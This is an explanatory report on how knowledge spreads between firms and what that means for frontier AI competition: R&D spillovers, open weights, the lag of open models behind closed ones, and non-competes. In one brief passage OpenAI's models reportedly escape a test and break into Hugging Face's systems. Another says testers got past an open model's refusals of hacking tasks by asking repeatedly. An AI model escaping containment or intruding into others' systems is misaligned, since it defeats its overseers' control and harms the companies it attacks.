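One way to estimate that loss is to compare the private return, which the innovating firm earns on its investment, with the social return, which also includes the benefits to everyone else. In an earlier study of 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and his co-workers put the median private return at 25 percent and the median social return at 56 percent. Two follow-up studies covered 20 innovations each. One found a private return of 36 percent and a social return of 70 percent, and the other found 24 and 99 percent.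 When the gap is this large, firms will reject some projects that would be well worth doing for society. Leaks explain only part of the gap, because much of the social return goes to customers who get a better or cheaper product.

It is also hard to tell how one firm's research affects another, because it may both produce ideas that the other firm can use and take away that firm's customers. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They measured how close American firms were in technology by comparing the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were as competitors by comparing the industries in which they made their sales. Two firms can be close in one way and distant in the other. For instance, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras might use similar imaging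 technology but have no customers in common.

Research by firms with similar technology made a firm more productive, while research by its direct competitors reduced its market value. To check that the research itself caused these effects, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects. The benefits to other firms were larger than the losses to competitors. They estimated a social return of about 55 percent and a private return of about 21 percent, close to Mansfield's figures despite the different method. This suggests that American firms do too little research from society's point of view, but it doesn't show whether they would do more if fewer ideas leaked.

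Richard Levin, Wesley Cohen and David Mowery used answers from the Yale survey to explain why some industries spend a larger share of sales on research than others. Industries with at least one strong form of protection introduced new products and processes faster, but didn't spend significantly more on research. A possible explanation is that strong protection encourages original research and discourages research aimed at copying, so total spending hardly changes.

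They also tested the old idea that concentrated industries do more research. Research spending was highest in moderately concentrated industries, but after they accounted for firms' technological opportunities and ability to protect their innovations, the effect of concentration shrank to about a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. A monopoly's profits may therefore matter less for research than people often assume.

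### Doing research in order to learn from others

Arrow's argument treats copying as something any firm can do if the information is available. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal disputed this in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). A firm needs what they called absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge from outside, and it gets much of that ability by doing research itself. In their model,

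useful knowledge = own research + share absorbed × share leaked × rivals' research

and the share absorbed rises with the firm's own research.

For example, suppose rivals do 200 units of research and half of it leaks. A firm that does 20 units of its own can absorb only a tenth of the 100 units available, for a total of 30. If it raises its own research to 60 units, it can absorb half, for a total of 110. The 40 extra units of research have added 80 units of knowledge, compared with only 40 if nothing leaked. So leaks can make a firm's own research more worthwhile. But rivals also learn the firm's discoveries through leaks, which makes the research less worthwhile, and in Cohen and Levinthal's model either effect can be larger.

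In the Yale survey, Levin and colleagues asked managers how their firms learned about rivals' technology. Managers rated independent research highest on average. For new products it scored 5.0 out of 7, ahead of taking the product apart (4.8), buying a licence (4.6), hiring the rival's researchers (4.1), reading publications (4.1) and talking to the rival's employees (3.6). One manager explained that working out what a competitor had done often helped the firm's own research in other areas. In about a third of industries, though, managers rated hiring the rival's researchers the best way to learn about new processes.

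Leaks probably help companies near the frontier more than companies far behind it, because a company needs related expertise to use what it learns from others (its "absorptive capacity"). A rumour that a rival has stopped using some training method may save months of work for a team struggling with the same method, but it would be of little use to someone who has never trained a large model.

### When joint research raises investment

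Companies that can't stop leaks might agree to plan their research together. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out when this would increase investment in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Their model has two firms that sell the same product. First they choose how much research to do, and then they compete on sales. Research lowers production costs, and a share β of each firm's cost reduction spills over to the other. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of research,

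firm 1's unit cost = A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost without any research. Each firm pays γx²/2 for its research, so each extra unit of research costs more than the one before. If the price falls in a straight line as the firms sell more, starting from a and dropping by b for each unit sold, firm 1 will sell

[a − A + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

The last term in the brackets shows how firm 2's research affects firm 1. The research lowers firm 1's costs by β, which helps firm 1, but it lowers firm 2's costs by the full amount, which makes firm 2 a tougher competitor. In this model a firm's own cost counts twice as much as its rival's, so the overall effect is 2β − 1, which is negative when β is below one half and positive when β is above it.

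Unlike firms acting separately, firms planning research together take this effect on each other into account. They agree to do less research if β is below one half, because each firm's research then harms the other, and more if β is above one half, because it then helps the other.

The table shows one illustrative case, in which b × γ is 3. All figures are relative to two firms acting separately with no spillovers.

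| Share that spills over (β) | Research per firm, separately | Research per firm, jointly | Fall in unit cost, separately | Fall in unit cost, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46 | 100 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 77 | 115 | 115 |
| 1 | 50 | 121 | 100 | 242 |

Leaks can reduce investment in research without slowing progress. When the two firms act separately and everything spills over, each does only half as much research as it would with no spillovers, but costs fall by just as much because each also benefits from everything the other discovers. Economists call the drop in research the incentive effect and the benefit from the other firm's discoveries the efficiency effect.

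This result depends on the two firms discovering different things. If both are working on the same ideas, as frontier AI developers often seem to be, a leak gives the recipient information it would soon have found anyway. The efficiency effect is then smaller, although the leak still saves some duplicated work. The model also does not cover what else the firms might agree on once they are talking to each other.

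### Why rivals sometimes share willingly

Some firms pass know-how to competitors on purpose. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) describes interviews with managers at 11 American steel minimill companies, which make steel by melting scrap. Ten of the companies routinely traded secret process know-how with other firms, and some traded with direct competitors. They sometimes trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up its equipment.

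Most of this exchange happened between engineers who had met at conferences or elsewhere. An engineer with a difficult problem would phone someone at another firm. If the information was vital to that firm's competitive position, the person who took the call kept it to himself. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed likely to know something valuable in future, he helped. The engineers kept no accounts of these favours but expected them to be returned.

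The engineers sometimes misjudged what to share. One company had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and it earned an extra $140 a ton for several years. By comparison, a ton of ordinary wire rod cost $284 to make. The company's production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department and seems to have ended the advantage.

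The eleventh company, Quanex, didn't trade know-how. It said it had nothing to learn from minimills and that its real competitors were makers of speciality steel, who normally kept their methods secret. In less systematic interviews, von Hippel found that trading was common in aerospace but rare or absent among firms that made parts from powdered metal.

This kind of trading helps only the firms that take part, because they keep the information secret from everyone else. A newcomer with nothing to offer gets nothing. If engineers at frontier AI developers behaved in the same way, smaller companies would gain nothing. The engineers would also share many small improvements and hold back the big ones. On Hanson's view of innovation, the small improvements together would matter more than the big ones.

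Firms in other industries shared know-how more openly. In the Cleveland district of north-east England, ironmakers between 1850 and 1875 built taller furnaces and used hotter air, which saved fuel. The economist Robert Allen found that some of them published their designs and results for any competitor to read. Von Hippel suspected that they withheld the most valuable details to trade, or published those details only once they had lost their value.

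Sharing like this can be rational because it may not destroy the innovator's profits, as Bessen and Nuvolari explain in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019). A new technology often exists alongside an older one for decades because firms can't expand use of the new one quickly. During that time, the older technology sets the market price.

Suppose the old method costs $80 a unit to run and the new one costs $50 plus $10 for equipment. As long as the market still needs some output from the old method, the price stays at about $80, and firms with the new method make $20 a unit. If one of them finds an improvement that saves another $5, its profit rises to $25. It loses nothing by sharing the improvement with another firm that already uses the new method, because that firm is already producing as much as it can and so the price doesn't change. The profits disappear only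 when the new method can supply the whole market, because competition then pushes the price down to $55.

Bessen and Nuvolari compared this model with three nineteenth-century cases of knowledge sharing. In all three, firms with the new technology kept earning high profits for at least a decade while they shared what they knew. A common obstacle to faster expansion was a shortage of people with the practical skill to build, run and maintain the new equipment.

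AI developers may be in a similar position when they sell work that people used to do and don't have enough chips to serve every customer. Human labour then helps to set the price, and a developer might lose little by sharing an improvement. But the economic model assumes many competing producers, and Bessen and Nuvolari warn that sharing can reduce the innovator's profits when firms have market power. Frontier developers are few and sell similar models, so each one's price depends a good deal on what the others charge. The economic model also assumes that a shared improvement won't let the recipient produce more, but in AI a more efficient method often lets a company serve more customers with the same chips.

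### How much applies to AI developers

Most of these figures describe American manufacturers in the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s. The Yale survey left out firms without publicly traded securities, so it missed most start-ups. Levin and colleagues thought that small new firms might depend more on patents because they lacked the sales and service operations that protected larger firms.

The biggest difference between AI and manufacturing is speed. Top AI models have lately led for only weeks or a few months. If rivals had needed a year to understand a new model and another one to three years to copy it, imitation could not explain such short leads. Either know-how spreads much faster in AI than it did in manufacturing, or the rivals were already working on the same ideas before the leader released anything, but the old surveys don't show which.

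Mansfield's 12 months also doesn't apply equally to every kind of AI know-how. A secret about a single model may be worthless after a year, since customers will have moved on to a newer one, but a good way of preparing training data or keeping thousands of chips busy can remain useful through several generations of models. If such a method stays secret for 12 months, it could help its owner with two or three releases before rivals have it.

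Managers' ranking of protections probably applies to AI better than the number of months know-how took to reach rivals. Rivals could look for ways around an AI developer's patents, so being first and keeping training methods secret are more practical than patenting. Absorptive capacity should matter at least as much as it did in chemicals or electronics, because using a new training method requires people who have trained large models before.

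The effect on investment is harder to judge. Arrow's argument applies to money spent on finding new methods, and total spending doesn't show whether that is higher or lower than it would be without leaks. Frontier developers are spending enormous sums even though their leads are short, but Anthropic's huge commitments, for example, are for chips and servers. Rivals can't copy these, and a developer can earn money from them even after its methods have leaked. Fast leaks might even encourage developers to spend more of their budgets on running known methods at a larger scale and less on looking for better ones.

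## Published research and open-weight models

A developer can learn a lot from the work its rivals publish, without hiring their staff or copying their products. Rivals may publish a paper, the training code, the training data or the weights, but rarely all four.

A paper describes a model's design and often gives its hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers and how fast training adjusts the weights. A company that reads the paper still has to write software to run the design on its own chips, collect and clean the data, and find out what the original team tried and abandoned. Published code removes much of the programming, though each company has to adapt it to its own hardware. Published data saves the work of gathering and filtering text. Published weights provide a finished model but don't show how to make a better one.

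### How outsiders rebuilt GPT-3

In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied how other groups reproduced GPT-3. OpenAI had described the model's design and settings in a paper but kept the code, data and weights private.

EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, began work in December 2020 and released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022. The group couldn't afford to search for good hyperparameters, so it based its choices on GPT-3's. Cottier guessed that this saved it two weeks. He estimated that the published settings would save someone building a full copy of GPT-3 about 8 percent of the compute, worth $440,000.

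Cottier thought that EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner with OpenAI's training code, and that the lack of a suitable dataset delayed it by another four weeks. He thought the code would have saved Meta, which built a full-sized copy called OPT-175B, only about two weeks because Meta had more engineers and more experience. These are one person's guesses, with wide ranges. His range for EleutherAI's two-month delay, for example, is one to six months.

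The less experienced group had more to gain here, although absorptive capacity would suggest that experienced companies gain most from other people's knowledge. The likely reason is that working code already contains some of the skill that a newcomer lacks. Knowledge also flowed from newcomers to established companies when Meta trained OPT-175B on part of the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled without any funding.

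Cottier expected open weights to help people who apply models more than people who build new ones. Anyone with the weights can try different instructions or retrain the model for a particular task. He guessed that wide access to OPT-175B and another open model, BLOOM, would speed up progress on such tasks by about half a month. But the leading developers already had better models and their own code by the time these copies of GPT-3 arrived, two years after the original. To go further, they needed things that old weights didn't provide: chips, data and engineers who could run larger training jobs.

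That reasoning is weaker now that open models trail the frontier by months instead of years. A company can skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from someone else's recent model, and many do. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a company that depends on adapting open models can move to a better base only when another developer releases one.

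### Leading developers publish less

In 2017 most leading AI developers were still fairly open. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* reports that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Companies had an incentive to allow this because talented researchers wanted to build a reputation, and so preferred employers that let them publish.

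Developers of GPT-3-like models still published most of their hyperparameters in 2022, but Cottier expected this to change as models became more valuable. He was 70 percent confident that the top three developers would be more closed, on average, in each following year.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers have run since 2023, scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about their training data and training compute. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

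Some of this drop comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers set stricter standards for several questions and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The stricter standards might account for part of the falls at Meta and Mistral, though the addition of new companies can't. The index also covers topics such as how people use a model, which matter to the public but wouldn't help a rival build one.

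Disclosure laws do little to reverse this. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A competitor would learn little about training methods from either document. The more detailed documentation that the EU requires goes to regulators and to companies that build on a model.

Some companies have also become more selective about releasing weights. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid API. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API.

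In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a closed model that scores about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google similarly releases the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps its main Gemini models closed. Both companies give outsiders a useful model while keeping the weights of their best one private.

The strongest open models now come mainly from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), and Z.ai (GLM). Outsiders' access to near-frontier weights therefore depends on a few companies continuing to release them. Any of these companies could withhold the weights of its new models, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and the open models already released would then fall further behind each month.

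### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time between the two dates.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on whether a difference in scores has to be statistically significant to count. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results and counts an open model as having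 caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score instead raised the average lag from four months to six.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so it may have widened a little.

The gap between open and closed models seems to have narrowed on computer hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the two Chinese open models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. Open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

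AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network that the model had to carry out alone. One attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was already behind the frontier seven months earlier. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But long attacks are closer to what a real hacker does, and the open models were further behind on them.

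These estimates all measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it, which may differ from how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, was about level with an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. If the best closed models have just improved sharply, open models can take much longer to catch up than the measured lag suggests.

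AISI warned about this in July, because two closed models released in April had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In an early test, AISI and its American counterpart tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

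Benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more aggressively. In a 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Public scores also leave out closed developers' unreleased models.

Other errors can make open models look weaker than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may set the models up badly. AISI didn't adjust its methods to get the best from open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

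Open models appear to be about half a year behind the leading closed models on ordinary tests and further behind on some difficult work. Any company with enough chips can therefore run a model about as good as the leaders' models were roughly half a year ago, without doing any research. This limits how long a leader can charge a high price for an ability that no one else offers. Open developers may have got this close partly by training on closed models' outputs.

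### Why a company might open its model

Companies give away model weights or code partly to increase demand for complementary assets, such as chips. The chip company Nvidia, for instance, published the code for its Megatron language model but not the weights. The code encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips, but the finished weights might have made that training unnecessary.

Xu and colleagues study a different reason, the experience customers gain by using a model. Their mathematical model covers two periods. An established developer, the incumbent, chooses a fee and a level of openness. A second company, the deployer, pays the fee and adapts the incumbent's model into an application. In the second period, a new developer, the entrant, offers a competing model, and the deployer can switch.

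Openness here means everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documents and tools. If Q is the quality of the application, which also determines how much people use it, the first-period cost of adapting the model is

c × Q² / (1 + openness)

where c sets the general level of costs. Openness therefore attracts use right away. But some of the published tools and information also work with other models, which makes it cheaper to switch to the entrant later. On the other side, the deployer's staff learn the incumbent's model by working with it, which makes it cheaper to stay. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays if

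k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

where k measures how much each unit of use teaches the deployer about this particular model.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one set of illustrative values from the paper. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1, and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Learning (k) | Incumbent's strategy | First fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Deployer's second choice |
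|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Entrant |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Incumbent |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Incumbent |

When the deployer learns little, keeping it as a customer would cost the incumbent too much, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and loses the customer. With somewhat more learning, the customer is worth keeping, and the incumbent restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is strong, the incumbent cuts its fee and makes the model more open. The low fee encourages so much use that the deployer becomes attached to the model despite the published material. Openness then strengthens the incumbent, which sells more in both periods.

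A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire. In the last row, raising openness from 1.41 to 1.5 makes the deployer switch. The incumbent no longer has a reason to charge little at first, so it raises its fee to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss is larger than the later gain. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience also carries over to other models, because the incumbent then has a harder time keeping the deployer.

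The economic model's main weakness for this subject is its assumption that the incumbent always controls the price of its service. Once a developer publishes the weights, other companies can run the same AI model and charge less. Xu and colleagues have in mind companies such as Alibaba, which releases Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud. They also assume that both developers' AI models are about equally capable, and they leave out research, so the entrant never uses the published material to build a better one. The results are therefore most relevant to competition for customers between similar AI models, and much less relevant to how openness affects the technical lead.

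### Whether openness makes the race more dangerous

Bostrom thought that publishing code and scientific ideas promptly, which he called openness, would probably do good in the near term. He worried that it would shrink the leading developer's lead in the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

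A small lead gives a developer little time to be careful. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer that is a year ahead can do the work and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead has to skip it or let someone else win. With enough competitors, at least one will probably skip it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

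Bostrom also saw an important benefit in a tighter race, which makes it less likely that one developer can keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Preventing that was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Its co-founder Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

But openness could also help a small group. If development is closed, a group has to make every discovery itself, which favours large organisations. If everything except one final insight is public, a small team might supply that insight. Suppose that under secrecy a group's chance of winning rises with the square of its size. A team of 10 would then have a hundredth of the chance of a team of 100. Openness might raise that to a tenth. This matters only if ideas are the bottleneck. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness favours whoever owns the most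 chips.

One reply to Bostrom is that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. He doubted this because developers who share code may also share its faults, and their systems could then all fail in the same way. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) discusses another possibility, which is to open some parts of the work and not others. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, which lets outsiders contribute and supervise while giving away less of the developer's lead.

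The record since 2017 suggests that AI developers can stay close competitors without sharing much of their research. Leading developers publish less than they used to, yet in 2026 the best model has usually led for only weeks or a few months. If closed rivals are already that close, publishing somewhat less won't give any of them six months for safety work. Open models also limit what closed developers could achieve by slowing down together. Open models trail closed ones by about half a year, so a six-month pause could use up most or all of the closed developers' lead over companies that carried on.

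### The open-weights letter

The debate became a public dispute in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American frontier models. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

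Google and OpenAI also signed, though both keep their best models closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Neither side is a neutral judge of how open weights affect competition. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and cheap models increase demand for all three, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

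The signatories argued that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. Customers could run a model themselves instead of depending on one supplier. The signatories added that relying on a few closed models would leave a few companies in control of critical technology, and that outsiders might not notice when those models fail.

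In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and denied ever having sought a ban. But he objected that developers can't withdraw weights after releasing them. He wanted compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The letter's signatories conceded the point about withdrawal. It matters because the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or fix a weak safeguard, but once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a private copy. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

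Nvidia answered that these risks are not unique to open models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. That is true, and the same article gives an example. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. But Nvidia's answer doesn't address the problem of recall. OpenAI could still change or switch off its models after the break-in, whereas the publisher of an open model can't change or switch off other people's copies.

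How much this matters depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories said defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thought biology might be different, because an attacker could make a dangerous virus quickly while developing a defence might take years. Bostrom had raised the same concern in 2017, noting that the more people can make such a weapon, the more likely someone is to release it.

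Open models can't be recalled once released, which also benefits competition. A supplier can raise the price of a closed model, change it or stop offering it, but a company that has downloaded an open model can keep using it. Each release therefore permanently raises the minimum level of AI available to everyone with the chips to run it, though it can't guarantee access to anything better. Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would train a more powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. In that case, the number of weaker models free to download would make no difference.

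## Staff who change employers or found rivals

Leading developers publish less than they used to, but their researchers still change jobs and take a lot of unpublished knowledge with them. They can legally use their general skill in a new job, but not their old employer's secrets, even ones they have only memorised.

Knowledge of what doesn't work is hard to classify as either a trade secret or general skill. Suppose a team has ten plausible fixes for a training problem, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Trying them one at a time in random order takes five and a half months on average. If a new colleague has already seen five of the bad ones fail elsewhere, the average drops to three months. She can steer the team away from those five without handing over a document or explaining herself, just by seeming unenthusiastic when somebody proposes one. The results of failed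 experiments can be trade secrets, but a sense of what will fail is also a large part of a researcher's experience, and she may not know which she is drawing on.

Employers generally make staff sign confidentiality agreements, but as Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) point out in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, breaches are hard to detect or prove. A non-compete clause avoids this problem by barring employees from working for a competitor for some period after they leave, so the employer only has to show where the person works. In some American states, an employer can get a similar result without such a clause, under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. It asks a court to restrict or block the move, arguing that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee will inevitably use the former employer's secrets.

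### California and Michigan

California law makes non-compete clauses void. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this caused Silicon Valley's rapid job-changing, which earlier writers had attributed to its culture. He called the ban a "historical accident" of hurried nineteenth-century law-making. If he was right, nobody designed the ban to help technology companies, which makes it more useful as evidence of its effects on them.

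Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of Gilson's argument in 2006, using monthly data from a US government household survey in 20 large metropolitan areas. They found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 percent more often than the sample average. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests a statewide cause. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, although the state's ban on noncompete agreements covered them too. The ban may therefore matter only where engineers already have good reasons to move. The economists had no direct evidence that the law was responsible and could not rule out local culture as the cause.

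Michigan is a better test because its law changed suddenly. The state had banned non-competes since 1905. In March 1985 it passed a general reform of its competition law that repealed the ban, apparently by mistake. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes as a reason for the bill, and a Michigan lawyer told Marx and colleagues that the change came "out of the blue".

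Marx and colleagues followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a change of employer whenever an inventor's successive patents belonged to different organisations. Compared with inventors in the other states, those in Michigan became 19.8 percent less likely to change employers. The drop was larger for specialists, at about 30 percent for inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average. A speech recognition scientist, to take their example, will mostly get offers from competitors, while a general programmer can find work in an unrelated industry.

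Patents are an imperfect way to track careers, since they miss anyone who doesn't patent and any job between two patents. The 19.8 percent also excludes employees of car companies, who became more mobile over the same period, perhaps because of upheavals in the industry. But the new law should have restrained car engineers too, and the main result was much weaker when they were included. Enforcement also weakened after the initial rise. One Michigan lawyer rated it 1 out of 10 before the repeal, 8 just afterwards, and later between 4 and 6, as judges "got sick of noncompetes".

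The Michigan figure gives a rough idea of how much non-competes could lengthen a technical lead. In the simple lead model, a leader whose secrets last 12 months and who makes 30 percent of its progress privately is 3.6 months ahead. Suppose secrets leak only through hiring, and hiring drops by 19.8 percent. The average secret then lasts about 15 months, and the lead grows to 4.5 months. In practice the effect would be smaller, because rivals also rediscover secrets independently.

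### Whether mobility helps innovation

Free movement of staff can help innovation because it brings engineers to the companies with the best ideas. It can also harm innovation, because a company has less reason to develop knowledge that its staff may soon take to a rival. The evidence on which effect is larger is mixed.

Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay compared inventors in American states whose courts adopted the inevitable-disclosure doctrine with inventors in unaffected states. They found that the doctrine harmed innovation, as measured by patents. Companies' switching from patents to secrecy explained some of the effect, and the results were also consistent with inventors having less reason to impress other employers. The data did not support the explanation that people moved less and so combined fewer ideas.

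Ivan Png, on the other hand, found that stronger state trade-secret laws were associated with higher research spending by larger companies and those in high-technology industries. The two findings may be compatible. A company that trusts the courts to protect its secrets might well spend more on research and patent less of what it finds. Patent counts would then understate its progress, while research spending doesn't measure how much the company achieved or how much its rivals learned.

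The evidence on new firms is more consistent. Staff often leave to start companies after their employer goes public or is bought. Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson found, as Marx and colleagues report, that when this happened to biotechnology companies, proportionally more new biotechnology firms followed in states that did not enforce non-competes. In Michigan, technical staff became more likely to switch industry after 1985, and those who switched earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). Fewer workers also moved into new types of job. Some inventors left for states that didn't enforce the clauses, and the effect was strongest among those with the most influential work. Non-competes thus seem to protect established companies partly at the expense of new ones, whatever their effect on total research.

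The United States has no national rule on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission voted in April 2024 to ban most of them, but a court struck the rule down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so California's ban covers much of the frontier workforce anyway.

### What records of AI hiring show

Two studies have used online career profiles to follow AI staff between companies. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, asked whether companies become more productive when they hire from employers with a lot of AI expertise. They started with about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified AI workers by keywords in their job titles or descriptions. Their main sample has 3,502 publicly traded American companies.

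They calculated an "AI pool" for each company, the average share of staff working on AI at the firms it had hired AI workers from, weighted by the number hired from each. If a company hired eight AI workers from firms where 2 percent of staff worked on AI and two from firms where 10 percent did, its AI pool would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percent. They then estimated how sales varied with this pool among companies in the same industry, allowing for differences in materials, capital and staff.

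A larger pool was associated with slightly higher sales. The estimate was around 0.5 percent, which implies that doubling the pool raises sales by about a third of a percent. Earlier studies had estimated 2 to 3 percent for ordinary IT staff. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times larger than IT spillovers, but only after adjusting for the number of workers. AI workers were about 0.2 percent of the workforce and IT workers about 2 percent, and dividing each effect by the group's share gives a ratio between 1.7 and 2.5. An AI hire may therefore carry more useful knowledge than an IT hire, but the total spillover from AI hiring was smaller.

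Successful companies may attract better people, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect who can move but shouldn't otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The effect remained positive, but its size changed enough that they drew conclusions only about its direction.

They also report that the benefit came mainly from hiring from flat organisations, meaning those with few layers of management. This is less convincing, because they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of levels, and allowed at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 staff and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 staff and five levels scores 10. The measure depends so heavily on size that the result may mean companies benefit from hiring from large firms.

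Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, examined who does the hiring. They used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They defined each region's core as the top tenth of firms by how central they were in the flow of staff.

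| | AI staff | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hires going to the top tenth of firms, 2010 | 55.8% | about 83% |
| Share of hires going to the top tenth of firms, 2022 | 73.0% | about 83% |
| Core firms still in the core a year later, US | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Core firms still in the core a year later, Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Core firms still in the core a year later, Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

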